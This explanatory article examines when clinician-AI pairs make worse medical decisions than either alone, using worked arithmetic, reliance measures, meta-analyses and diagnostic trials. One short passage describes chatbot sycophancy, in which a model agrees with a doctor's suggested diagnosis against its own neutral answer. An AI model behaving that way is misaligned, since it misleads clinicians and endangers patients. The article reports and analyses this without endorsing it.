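# The malignant meld in healthcare: when clinicians and AI decide worse together than apart

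## What "malignant meld" means

A malignant meld, in healthcare, is a combination of a person and an AI system that makes worse decisions than either would alone. Such a combination would be a counterexample to the common claim that a clinician working with an AI must be safer than either working alone. That claim is based on the idea that the software catches what a tired doctor misses and the doctor catches the software's mistakes.

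The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before it takes effect, according to BMJ (2026). The article calls the assumption behind this advice fragile, because clinicians who are already short of time and attention would also have to detect and correct the errors of a system whose workings they cannot see. Professional bodies also want physicians to keep the central role. The American Medical Association promotes the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that software should assist a physician's judgement, and the American College of Physicians wants AI to complement physicians' decisions, not replace them (Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). At the Association of Health Care Journalists' fall 2026 summit, leading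 physicians called for "blended intelligence" (Yousry, *Can AI humanize medicine?*, 2026).

A stronger version of the claim appears in *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, which describes a growing body of evidence that clinicians and AI together can outperform either one alone. It attributes the advantage to combining the AI's pattern recognition with the clinician's grasp of context. In one study it cites, AI drafted chest X-ray reports, which made reporting faster and more sensitive, meaning that fewer abnormalities were missed. This gain over unassisted radiologists supports only half of the claim, which also needs a comparison with the AI alone.

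In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a human who steps in to correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They rely on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis shows no overall effect in its studies from 2022–23.

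The phrase "malignant meld" itself has no traceable standard definition. Read strictly, it covers only a pair that does worse than both of its members, which is a much rarer thing than a pair that merely disappoints. (It has nothing to do with the MELD score, which, as Mayo Clinic explains, ranks people waiting for a liver transplant by urgency.)

### Three meanings of "worse"

Suppose that a clinician alone gets a share H of cases right, the AI alone gets a share A right, and the pair, deciding together, gets a share P right. The better member is whichever of the two scores higher alone. Someone who calls the pair "worse" could then mean any of these:

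- The pair is worse than its better member: P is below the higher of H and A.
- The pair is worse than the clinician alone: P is below H.
- The pair is worse than both: P is below the lower of H and A.

Strictly, a clinician and an AI form a malignant meld only if they do worse together than either would alone. Such a pair also fails the other two comparisons, but a pair can fail either of those and still do better than one of its members.

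*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The combined result was 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the comparison. The 4-point loss occurred because people were poor judges of when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. The review discusses the case under the heading "negative synergy", but it is not a malignant meld, because the two together still did better than people alone.

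On real patient cases, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians who used GPT-4 reached 76%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of the JAMA essay. The physicians using GPT-4 did worse than the model alone, but these scores can't establish a malignant meld because they don't include physicians working without it. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

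A pair can also do worse than the clinician alone. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw systematically biased AI predictions, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided baseline. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports a baseline of around 73%, so the pair ended up near 62%. But if the biased model scored below 62% by itself, the pair still did better than the model, so the result is harmful but not a malignant meld in the strict sense.

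The strict pattern did appear in a study of laypeople by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* and discussed in BJGP Life. The researchers gave people medical scenarios and let some of them use AI chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally consult at home. The chatbot users were less likely than the control group to identify the relevant conditions. They also did worse than the chatbots alone, which performed dramatically better when the researchers gave them the cases directly. In choosing the right level of care, such as self-care or an ambulance, the chatbot users did no better than the control group. The study therefore met the strict definition on one question but not the other, so whether a pair meets it can depend on what the study scored. Unlike doctors, the participants may not have known which symptoms to type in.

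The three meanings partly coincide once we know whether the clinician or the AI is better alone. If the AI is better, a pair that does worse than the clinician has also done worse than the AI. But if the clinician is better, the pair can still beat the AI, as may have happened in the Jabbour study. This distinction matters more as AI overtakes clinicians on some tasks. On 377 complex cases, OpenAI's o3, already an old model, ranked the correct diagnosis first 60% of the time, epocrates reports, while internists scored 15.9% on a subset of those cases. In radiology, however, AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to the JAMA essay. A pair that falls equally far below the clinician's own score could therefore be a malignant meld in diagnosis from written cases but something milder in radiology.

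The comparison a hospital should care about depends on what it would do otherwise. If the alternative is a doctor without AI, the hospital needs to know whether P is above H. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* treats this as the relevant question for clinical practice. If the alternative is an AI that acts without a doctor, the hospital needs to know whether P is above A. A trial that compares only doctors with AI and doctors without it cannot show whether the AI would have done better alone, so it cannot distinguish a malignant meld from the harm done by a poor tool.

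How clinicians and AI are tested "alone" also matters. Medical Economics reports that in one comparison that the JAMA essay cites, Microsoft's diagnostic system reached the right answer roughly four times as often as physicians, but those physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet access. Few doctors practise like that. An artificially low H makes both the AI and the pair look better than they would in a hospital. Conversely, researchers have tested many models with no setup for the clinical task, which understates A.

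All these scores are averages over many cases. If bad advice leads a clinician to abandon one correct diagnosis, that alone is not a malignant meld, because advice from the same source may have corrected five wrong ones.

### The forms of clinical AI

The pairing of clinician and AI takes three common forms in clinics, depending on whether the software is a risk score or alert, an image reader, or a chatbot.

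Risk-score software runs in the background and estimates from a patient's records how likely the patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or otherwise deteriorate. It alerts staff when the estimate passes a threshold. In *AI versus physicians*, a podcast of the Canadian Medical Association Journal, the Toronto internist Amol Verma discusses one such early-warning system, which improved the identification of high-risk patients compared with physicians' assessments alone. The doctor or nurse who receives the alert makes the final decision. When no alert comes, staff must still decide whether to act, but nothing prompts them to, and they may take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

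An AI image reader marks what looks abnormal on an X-ray, a scan or the video from a colonoscopy, and the radiologist or the doctor performing the examination decides what the marks mean. City Journal, a US policy magazine, reports that more than 1,200 AI applications have FDA approval, up from roughly 40 a decade earlier, and that most are meant to help doctors read radiological scans. Doctors can have a smaller role in screening programmes. Medicine@Brown, Brown University's medical magazine, describes a camera that photographs the retina and sends the pictures to an algorithm, which looks for eye damage from diabetes. About 20 to 30 percent of patients screen positive. The rest do not go on to see an eye specialist, so for them the algorithm's reading comes close to being the final decision.

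The chatbot is the newest of the three. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. A doctor can describe a case, ask for possible diagnoses and challenge the reply. City Journal reports that some hospitals are experimenting with chatbots that advise doctors on diagnosis and treatment, while an unknown number of doctors and nurses use LLMs to keep records and write emails. Here too, the doctor makes the final decision. But patients also use chatbots with no clinician present, as in Bean and colleagues' study, and decide for themselves whether to call an ambulance or stay home.

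A human nearly always makes the final decision, at least formally. AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician as "the final filter" for all three kinds of AI output: a sepsis warning, a possible lung cancer on a radiograph, and a drafted message to a patient. It says clinicians have moved from making decisions to reviewing the AI's, often with little insight into how the AI reached them. Reaching an answer and deciding whether to accept someone else's are different skills, and a person can be good at only one of them.

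The order in which the clinician and the AI work also varies. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) cites a distinction between "human-first" arrangements, in which the clinician reaches a view before seeing the AI's advice, and "AI-first" ones, in which the advice comes at the start. A doctor who edits a message drafted by AI is working AI-first, even if no one chose that order.

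### Terms for how the pair goes wrong or right

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it failed to flag, because one relies on it. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) describes how this bias carries a model's errors into the human's decision. A trial in Lahore, which Bihorac describes, tested for this bias. One of its cases was a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse through the day, and a blood test that pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disorder of the signals between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested a different disease, ALS, and supported the suggestion with a test result that the physicians had never received. Physicians whose AI gave some flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI gave accurate advice throughout. Both groups had an AI, so the gap measures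 the effect of bad advice, not whether either group would have done better without AI.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake, is rejecting or discounting a machine's advice that would have improved the decision. It appears in about 75% of studies on the subject, according to Medical Economics, and is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. In a study of 227 radiologists summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an AI model outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, but access to its output did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists had looked at the advice but given it too little weight.

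A clinician and an AI can do worse together than either does alone only if they pick the wrong one of their two answers more often than chance would, or reach a wrong answer that neither would have given independently. A clinician who always accepted the AI's answer would match the AI's score, and one who always ignored it would match their own unaided score, so neither extreme produces a malignant meld.

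Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed, is a second way to reach that result. It is mainly a problem with chatbots, since a sepsis score is the same whatever the nurse thinks of the patient. If a doctor tells a chatbot that a case looks like pneumonia, the chatbot may agree even though it would have answered a neutral question differently. The doctor then treats the reply as a second opinion.

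Complementarity is the good outcome, in which a clinician and an AI are more accurate together than either is alone. Wilson and colleagues prefer the word "combination" for the general case, since the two have to combine before they can complement each other. They avoid "teammate" and "partner" because these words attribute human qualities to software. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of human-AI teams in healthcare, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that the team outperformed both of its members less often than expected.

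## The arithmetic of a joint decision

Whether a clinician and an AI do better or worse together depends on how often they make different mistakes and how well the clinician chooses between their answers when they disagree. A small worked example with invented numbers shows both effects.

Suppose that a clinician and an AI each assess the same 1,000 cases. The clinician alone gets 800 right and the AI alone gets 850 right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases that defeat the clinician than on any others. The AI then gets 85% of the clinician's 800 correct cases right too, which makes 680, and the other groups follow in the same way:

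| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Clinician wrong | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The clinician sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. Assume for now that a case both get right stays right and a case both get wrong stays wrong. The result then depends on the 290 cases in which only one of them is right, and two numbers describe how the clinician handles those:

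- r is the chance that the clinician sides with the AI when only the AI is right.
- w is the chance that the clinician sides with the AI when only the clinician is right.

Algorithm aversion lowers r, and automation bias raises w. The number of correct joint decisions is:

680 + 120(1 − w) + 170r

The same clinician and the same AI can now produce very different results:

- If r = 0.8 and w = 0.2, they get 680 + 96 + 136 = 912 cases right, which is better than either alone.
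- If r = 0.5 and w = 0.5, as when the clinician settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, they get 680 + 60 + 85 = 825 right, which is between the two.
- If r = 0.3 and w = 0.6, they get 680 + 48 + 51 = 779 right, which is worse than either alone and so a malignant meld.

The clinician alone makes 800 correct decisions. The AI's advice adds 170r correct decisions and removes 120w, so the pair does worse than the clinician alone when 170r is less than 120w. The AI alone makes 850 correct decisions. The clinician adds 120(1 − w) by rightly overruling the AI and removes 170(1 − r) by wrongly overruling it, so the pair does worse than the AI alone when 120(1 − w) is less than 170(1 − r). Because the AI is more accurate than the clinician, a pair that does worse than the clinician also does worse than the AI. A malignant meld therefore occurs when 170r is less than 120w, which means r is less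 than about 71% of w.

In other words, w must be well above r, which in this model means choosing worse than chance. A clinician who accepts half of the AI's useful corrections (r = 0.5) must keep w below 0.29 to outperform the AI.

### When errors overlap

A blurred scan or an unusual form of a disease can mislead both the clinician and the AI, so their errors may not be independent. If their accuracies stay at 80% and 85% but the number of cases that both get wrong rises from 30 to 100 in 1,000, both are right in 750 cases, only the clinician in 50 and only the AI in 100. A clinician who settled every disagreement correctly would then be right in 900 cases instead of 970, so the highest possible joint accuracy falls from 97% to 90%.

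The lowest possible score also rises, because someone who settled every disagreement wrongly would get 750 cases right instead of 680. With r = 0.3 and w = 0.6, the values that produced the malignant meld, the pair now gets exactly 800 right, the same as the clinician alone. More overlap makes an AI both less useful and less dangerous as an adviser, since it leaves fewer disagreements to handle well or badly.

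It also makes agreement less reassuring. If each case is a yes-or-no question, the clinician and the AI agree on 710 cases in the first version of the example and are right in 96% of them. In the second version, they agree on 850 and are right in only 88%. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, a study of rectal cancer staging, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 35 cases and were right in 33. Both were wrong in the other two, so no method of choosing between their assessments could have given the correct answer.

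In *Reply to*, their answer to a comment on an earlier melanoma study, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) sorted 1,508 decisions by 109 dermatologists into the same groups as the table above. The dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first unaided and later with an AI that explained its suggestions. The dermatologist and the AI were both right in 853 cases, only the AI in 359, only the dermatologist in 146, and neither in 150. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in only about 100 cases. Wies and colleagues call the two independent because the dermatologists first answered without AI advice. Answering separately stops one from influencing the other, but a deceptive lesion can still fool both.

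A much smaller study points the other way. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, the AI did badly on seven of 30 mammograms and most radiologists were wrong on six. Only one mammogram was in both groups, compared with an average of 1.4 expected if the errors were independent. Thirty images are too few to show that errors in mammography are independent, but the overlap can differ from task to task.

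*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) presents a theorem on how correlated two members' errors can be if the pair is to outperform its better member by combining answers according to each member's confidence. When both members are 80% accurate, the pair can outperform either member alone only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. The limit becomes stricter as the members become more accurate, so progress in AI does not by itself make it easier for a pair to outperform its better member. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives similar conditions and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting tasks. Prompts meant to make the models err on different cases from people had little effect.

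Overlap limits how much a pair can gain, but it doesn't explain why the pair would do worse than the clinician alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how reliable each source is and weighs them accordingly. An AI can never make this person's decisions worse, because they would ignore any advice that didn't help. So when a real clinician does worse with an AI, the cause must be how they weigh its advice, which r and w measure.

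### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a case both get right stays right. Among the dermatologists, 58 of the 853 cases that both had got right ended up wrong, while 19 of the 150 that both had got wrong ended up right. Their r was 199 out of 359, or 0.55, and their w was 64 out of 146, or 0.44. The formula predicts 1,134 correct decisions from these values, but the dermatologists made 1,095 with the AI's help. The pair's accuracy was about 73%, compared with 66% for the dermatologists alone and 80% for the AI.

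Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations from the AI may have turned some doctors away from a correct answer. The dermatologists also saw each lesion again after at least two weeks, and some may have answered differently simply because people are not always consistent.

These reversals matter most for good doctors. Fifteen of the dermatologists were more accurate than the AI when they worked unaided. Of their 205 decisions, they got 179 right alone but only 167 right with the AI. The AI alone got 166 right, so two more errors with the AI would have made this group's result a malignant meld. Eight of their 38 errors with the AI were in cases that both the dermatologist and the AI had got right alone. The drop from 179 to 167 probably overstates the harm, because a group chosen for its high scores on one test will tend to score lower on the next, with or without AI.

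Diagnosis in a clinic is also rarely a choice between two fixed answers. Wilson and colleagues divide a combined decision into modelling, exchanging and resolving, and the formula covers only resolving. During the exchange, the doctor may settle on a third diagnosis, and a sycophantic chatbot may change its answer.

### Rules for combining two readings

Hospitals can leave disagreements to the clinician's judgement or set a rule for them in advance. Suppose a clinician and an AI screen people for a disease. The clinician flags 80% of those who have it and the AI flags 85% (their sensitivities). Each clears 90% of healthy people (their specificity). Assume again that their errors are independent.

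If a patient goes on to further tests only when both the clinician and the AI flag the case, the pair catches 68% of the disease (80% of 85%). It raises a false alarm for only 1% of healthy people, because both must be wrong. If a flag from either is enough, the pair misses the disease only when both miss it, so it catches 97%. But both must now clear a healthy person, so specificity falls to 81% (90% of 90%).

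For 1,000 people of whom 100 have the disease, the results are:

| | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 80 | 20 | 90 | 89.0% |
| AI alone | 85 | 15 | 90 | 89.5% |
| Both must flag | 68 | 32 | 9 | 95.9% |
| Either may flag | 97 | 3 | 171 | 82.6% |

"Both must flag" is more accurate than the clinician or the AI by over six points, but it misses 32 patients, more than either would alone. Accuracy does not reflect this drawback because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* points out that physicians typically do not weigh them equally, because the consequences differ. A missed cancer may be fatal, while a false alarm may lead to a second scan and some anxious days.

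Suppose that one miss does as much harm as ten false alarms. The clinician alone then causes 290 units of harm (20 × 10 + 90) and the AI alone causes 240. "Both must flag" is the most accurate arrangement in the table, but it causes 329 units, which makes it a malignant meld when judged by harm. "Either may flag" causes only 201, although it is the least accurate. In this example, the "both" rule does more harm than either the clinician or the AI alone once a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital may end up with this rule without choosing it, because a doctor who drops a suspicion whenever the AI doesn't flag the case is in effect requiring both to flag.

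Studies of brain haemorrhage on emergency CT scans show how the "either" rule can help and how it can harm. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covered 3,902 examinations and 176 confirmed haemorrhages. The AI systems flagged 24 haemorrhages that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist caught 16 of these, so the other eight would have gone unnoticed without AI. The researchers did not re-examine the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three systems had called negative, so the count excludes any haemorrhage that they all missed.

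*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* shows the trade-off more clearly. The AI services raised 293 false alarms and missed 45 haemorrhages, while radiologists who had seen the AI's output raised four false alarms and missed 12. Acting on every flag from either source would have caught at most 12 more haemorrhages than the radiologists did and raised at least 289 more false alarms.

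Breast screening programmes often use a different rule, in which two readers assess each mammogram and disagreements go to arbitration. *ScreenTrustCAD*, a trial described in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, replaced the second radiologist with an AI. This halved the number of independent human readings and preserved cancer detection, but arbitration increased by 38%. The arbitrators face the same problem as the clinician in the 1,000-case example, and how well the arrangement works depends on their own r and w. The best procedure also varies with the type of test. Cabitza and Campagner found that the traditional way of using an AI was the most accurate for reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), but that other protocols did better for MRI, X-rays and endoscopy.

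### Measuring reliance

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes two measures, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, that correspond to r and w. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to the AI's correct answer, which is r. "Relative self-reliance" is the share in which a person who was right keeps their answer against wrong advice, which is 1 − w.

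Both measures require a record of the person's answer before they saw the AI's. Many studies record only the final decision, so a doctor who already agreed with the AI looks the same as one who gave in to it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes cases of initial agreement from its measures of reliance.

Studies need to measure r and w separately, because people who follow the AI equally often can differ widely in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They score 100% if they reject only wrong advice, but 33.3% if they reject only correct advice.

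Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance can lead to the wrong recommendation. Many studies count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and any rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. By that count, the coin-tossing clinician from the first example over-relied on the AI 90 times (the 60 disagreements wrongly conceded, plus the 30 cases both got wrong) and under-relied on it 85 times, which would suggest trusting the AI less. But a clinician who can't tell good advice from bad would get more cases right by following this AI every time (850 instead of 825).

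Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the chance of following the AI when the two disagree, and they separate two kinds of loss. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. In the malignant meld above, the clinician sided with the AI in 123 of the 290 disagreements. A clinician who sided with it equally often, but only when it was right, would have made 923 correct decisions. Compared with the ceiling of 970, this clinician lost 47 correct decisions by following the AI too rarely and 144 by following it in the wrong cases. Telling this clinician to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would leave most of the loss in place.

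Doctors can benefit from AI advice even when they are poor at telling whether it is correct. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, asked 20 physicians to predict whether immunotherapy would control patients' lung cancer. The physicians adopted 74.5% of the tool's correct suggestions, but lung cancer specialists also followed 72.2% of its incorrect ones, and non-specialists 63.6%. Their accuracy still rose from 57% to 65%. This can happen when the AI is right in enough of the cases where it and the physicians disagree, just as 170r can exceed 120w even if r and w are almost equal. The physicians became better at recognising patients who would benefit, but their specificity fell slightly, meaning they became a little worse at recognising those who would not.

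*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) calls the influence an AI can have on human judgement "technology dominance". The paper divides this influence into a harmful part, automation bias, and a helpful part, which it calls algorithm appreciation. Its method sorts decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer were each right or wrong. The method therefore includes the reversals that the 1,000-case formula leaves out.

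The measure of automation bias compares x, the number of times people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, with y, the number of times they kept a right answer against wrong advice. With N decisions in total, it is:

[x / (N − x)] ÷ [y / (N − y)]

A value above 1 means that wrong advice misled people more often than they resisted it. For the dermatologists, x is 64 and y is 82, which gives 0.77. A second index compares rejections of correct advice with acceptances, and comes to 0.78. In the invented malignant meld, the two values are 1.5 and 2.5. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, prefer these ratios to r and w, partly because the ratios use the whole sample. The advantage seems small, because when N is large the first ratio nearly equals w / (1 − w) and so contains almost the same information as w.

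Campagner and colleagues applied the measures to four medical studies with more than 15,000 decisions. Overall, the index was 0.19 for automation bias and 2.00 for rejecting correct advice. These clinicians usually resisted wrong advice, but also rejected correct advice about twice as often as they took it. Most of the decisions came from endoscopy, so the overall figures mainly describe that field. In the MRI study, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries with a simulated AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's measured influence on them was close to zero. Their final answers matched the AI's 71% of the time, but their first answers had matched it about as often.

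Researchers still lack an agreed standard for measuring reliance. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the traditional definitions, ten used measures like r and w, and two used dominance. Twenty of the experiments tested novices, so most of what researchers know about measuring reliance comes from people with no expertise in the task.

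## How often the pair does worse

The JAMA essay relies on a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept those that reported how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how the two did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments and gave 370 comparisons, because many experiments tried several set-ups or measured several things.

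The experiments scored performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the pair scored 2.3 points lower. The averages across all 370 comparisons were:

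| Pair compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Its weaker member | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

On average, the pair did worse than its better member, better than the person alone, and far better than its weaker member, so the average pair was not a malignant meld. The paper's discussion can suggest otherwise, because it says that human-AI groups did "worse than either the human alone or the AI alone". Given the figures, this can only mean worse than whichever of the two was better.

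Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair fell below its better member in 175 of 315 comparisons, or 56%. The share that fell below both members must be much smaller, and we can estimate it roughly from the paper's averages and spreads. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the pair did worse than the person alone in about 10% of comparisons where the AI was the better member, and in about 29% where the person was. The 10% are all malignant melds, because a pair that did worse than the person also did worse than the better-performing AI. Some of the 29% may still have beaten the AI. Malignant melds would then make up between about 6% and 16% of all comparisons. The real share could be higher, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which AI helps people are more likely to be published.

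### When the AI is the better member

The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, as in 249 of the 370 comparisons, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) but better than the person alone (g = 0.74).

Two experiments by the same researchers show the difference. In the one described earlier, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the pair scored 4 points lower than the AI. In the other, people identified birds with help from an AI that was also 73% accurate. People alone scored 81%, and the pair scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

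That may be true, but the same split can arise even if people judge the AI's advice equally well in both situations. Suppose a clinician sides with the AI in 40% of the disagreements in which only the AI is right and in 20% of those in which only the clinician is right (r = 0.4 and w = 0.2). In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, where the clinician alone gets 800 right and the AI gets 850, they get 844 right together, which is fewer than the AI alone. If the clinician gets 850 right and the AI 800, they get 864 right together, which is more than either alone. A clinician who mostly keeps their own answer makes more mistakes by doing so when the AI is usually the one that is right. A hospital that upgrades its AI could therefore have doctors who make fewer mistakes than before but still more than the software alone.

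The type of task also mattered. When people chose from fixed options or gave a number, the pair did worse on average than its better member (g = −0.27). When they produced open-ended work, such as a text or an image, the pair did better on average (g = 0.19), but this result came from only 34 comparisons and was not clearly different from zero. Most experiments on diagnosis resemble the fixed-option tasks, while writing a letter to a patient is closer to the open-ended ones. The pair can still do worse than its better member on open-ended tasks. In one experiment, people edited an AI's draft summaries of online posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's drafts and 5.8 for summaries that people wrote by themselves. This was not a malignant meld because the pair did better than the AI alone.

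None of the paper's breakdowns separates medicine from other fields. The participants included doctors, but also students and people paid to do small tasks online. Experts and non-experts had the same average shortfall of 0.23, which is some reason to think the result applies to clinicians. But results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

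### Later pooled analyses

In October 2026 the same team published an update that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. The agents found 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than their better member (g = −0.35), so replacing older kinds of AI with chatbots had not removed the shortfall.

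The figure of −0.35 is less certain than the size of the collection suggests. It comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because the other experiments never measured the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20. The researchers checked the agents' work on samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The collection also mixes accuracy with speed and creative quality and, like the earlier one, covers many fields besides medicine.

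In analyses limited to medicine, AI also helps clinicians, but the gain can be small. A meta-analysis by Feuerriegel and co-authors, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies in which 498 physicians assessed cases with or without an LLM. The LLM improved their accuracy by an effect size of g = 0.20, less than a third of the average gain in the 2024 meta-analysis. On average, the pair did better than physicians alone, but this comparison doesn't show whether it did better than the LLM alone.

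The analysis of 52 clinical studies mentioned earlier, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, did address that question and rarely found complementarity. It also found that junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones, probably because they made more mistakes that AI could correct. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. They recommend trials in real clinical work that give priority to errors and patient safety.

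### Physicians with GPT-4

The scores mentioned earlier, 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it, come from the best-known clinical trial of such a pair. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested 50 US physicians in November and December 2023. There were 26 attending physicians, who had finished their training, and 24 residents, who were still in training. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and the other half to use only the usual resources.

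Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written patient cases, which the researchers had picked from a collection of 105 based on real patients. The collection had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave points for every part. A score of 76% is therefore the share of available points a physician earned, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly.

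Physicians without GPT-4 had a median score of 74%, and GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% over three runs through the cases. Physicians with GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone but no worse than physicians without it, so the pair was not a malignant meld.

That last conclusion is uncertain, because the estimated difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 points in favour of the group with GPT-4, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The data are compatible with a true loss of a few points, which would have made the pair worse than both members. They are also compatible with a modest benefit, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, points out. The review adds that the trial did not test why physicians failed to match the model. Poor prompts and a tendency to dismiss correct suggestions are only guesses at the reason.

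The comparison with GPT-4 alone was also uneven. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and gave the model each case in full, while the physicians had to decide what to type. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because blank answers earned no points. A physician who spends about nine minutes on a case is more likely to leave something out than a model that can fill in every box within seconds.

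### Newer trials with all three results

Few trials of more recent models report results for the clinician alone, the AI alone and the pair. *RareLens* (2026), a study of an LLM system for rare diseases, reports all three. Physicians improved substantially when they used the system but still scored lower than the system alone.

In the five-case comparison in *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, the pair did almost as well as the AI alone. Physicians alone averaged 29.0 points for overall decision quality, the AI 33.8, and physicians with the AI 33.6. The 0.2-point gap between the pair and the AI could easily be due to chance, particularly as the AI contributed only five answers. All three scored almost the same on diagnosing the disease, with the pair slightly ahead.

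The table applies the three meanings of "worse" to these results and to two studies from earlier sections.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Worse than better member? | Worse than person? | Worse than both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 92% | 76% | Yes | No | No |
| Dermatologists judging skin lesions | 66% | 80% | 73% | Yes | No | No |
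| *RareLens*, rare diseases | Lowest | Highest | Between | Yes | No | No |
| Traditional Chinese medicine, overall quality | 29.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 | Not clearly | No | No |
| Laypeople using chatbots, identifying conditions | Between | Highest | Lowest | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the laypeople formed a malignant meld, and only when they tried to identify conditions.

Some pairs do better than the AI alone. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. In response to the GPT-4 trial, another team redesigned how physicians and the model work together (*From Tool to Teammate*).

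### Limits of the laboratory evidence

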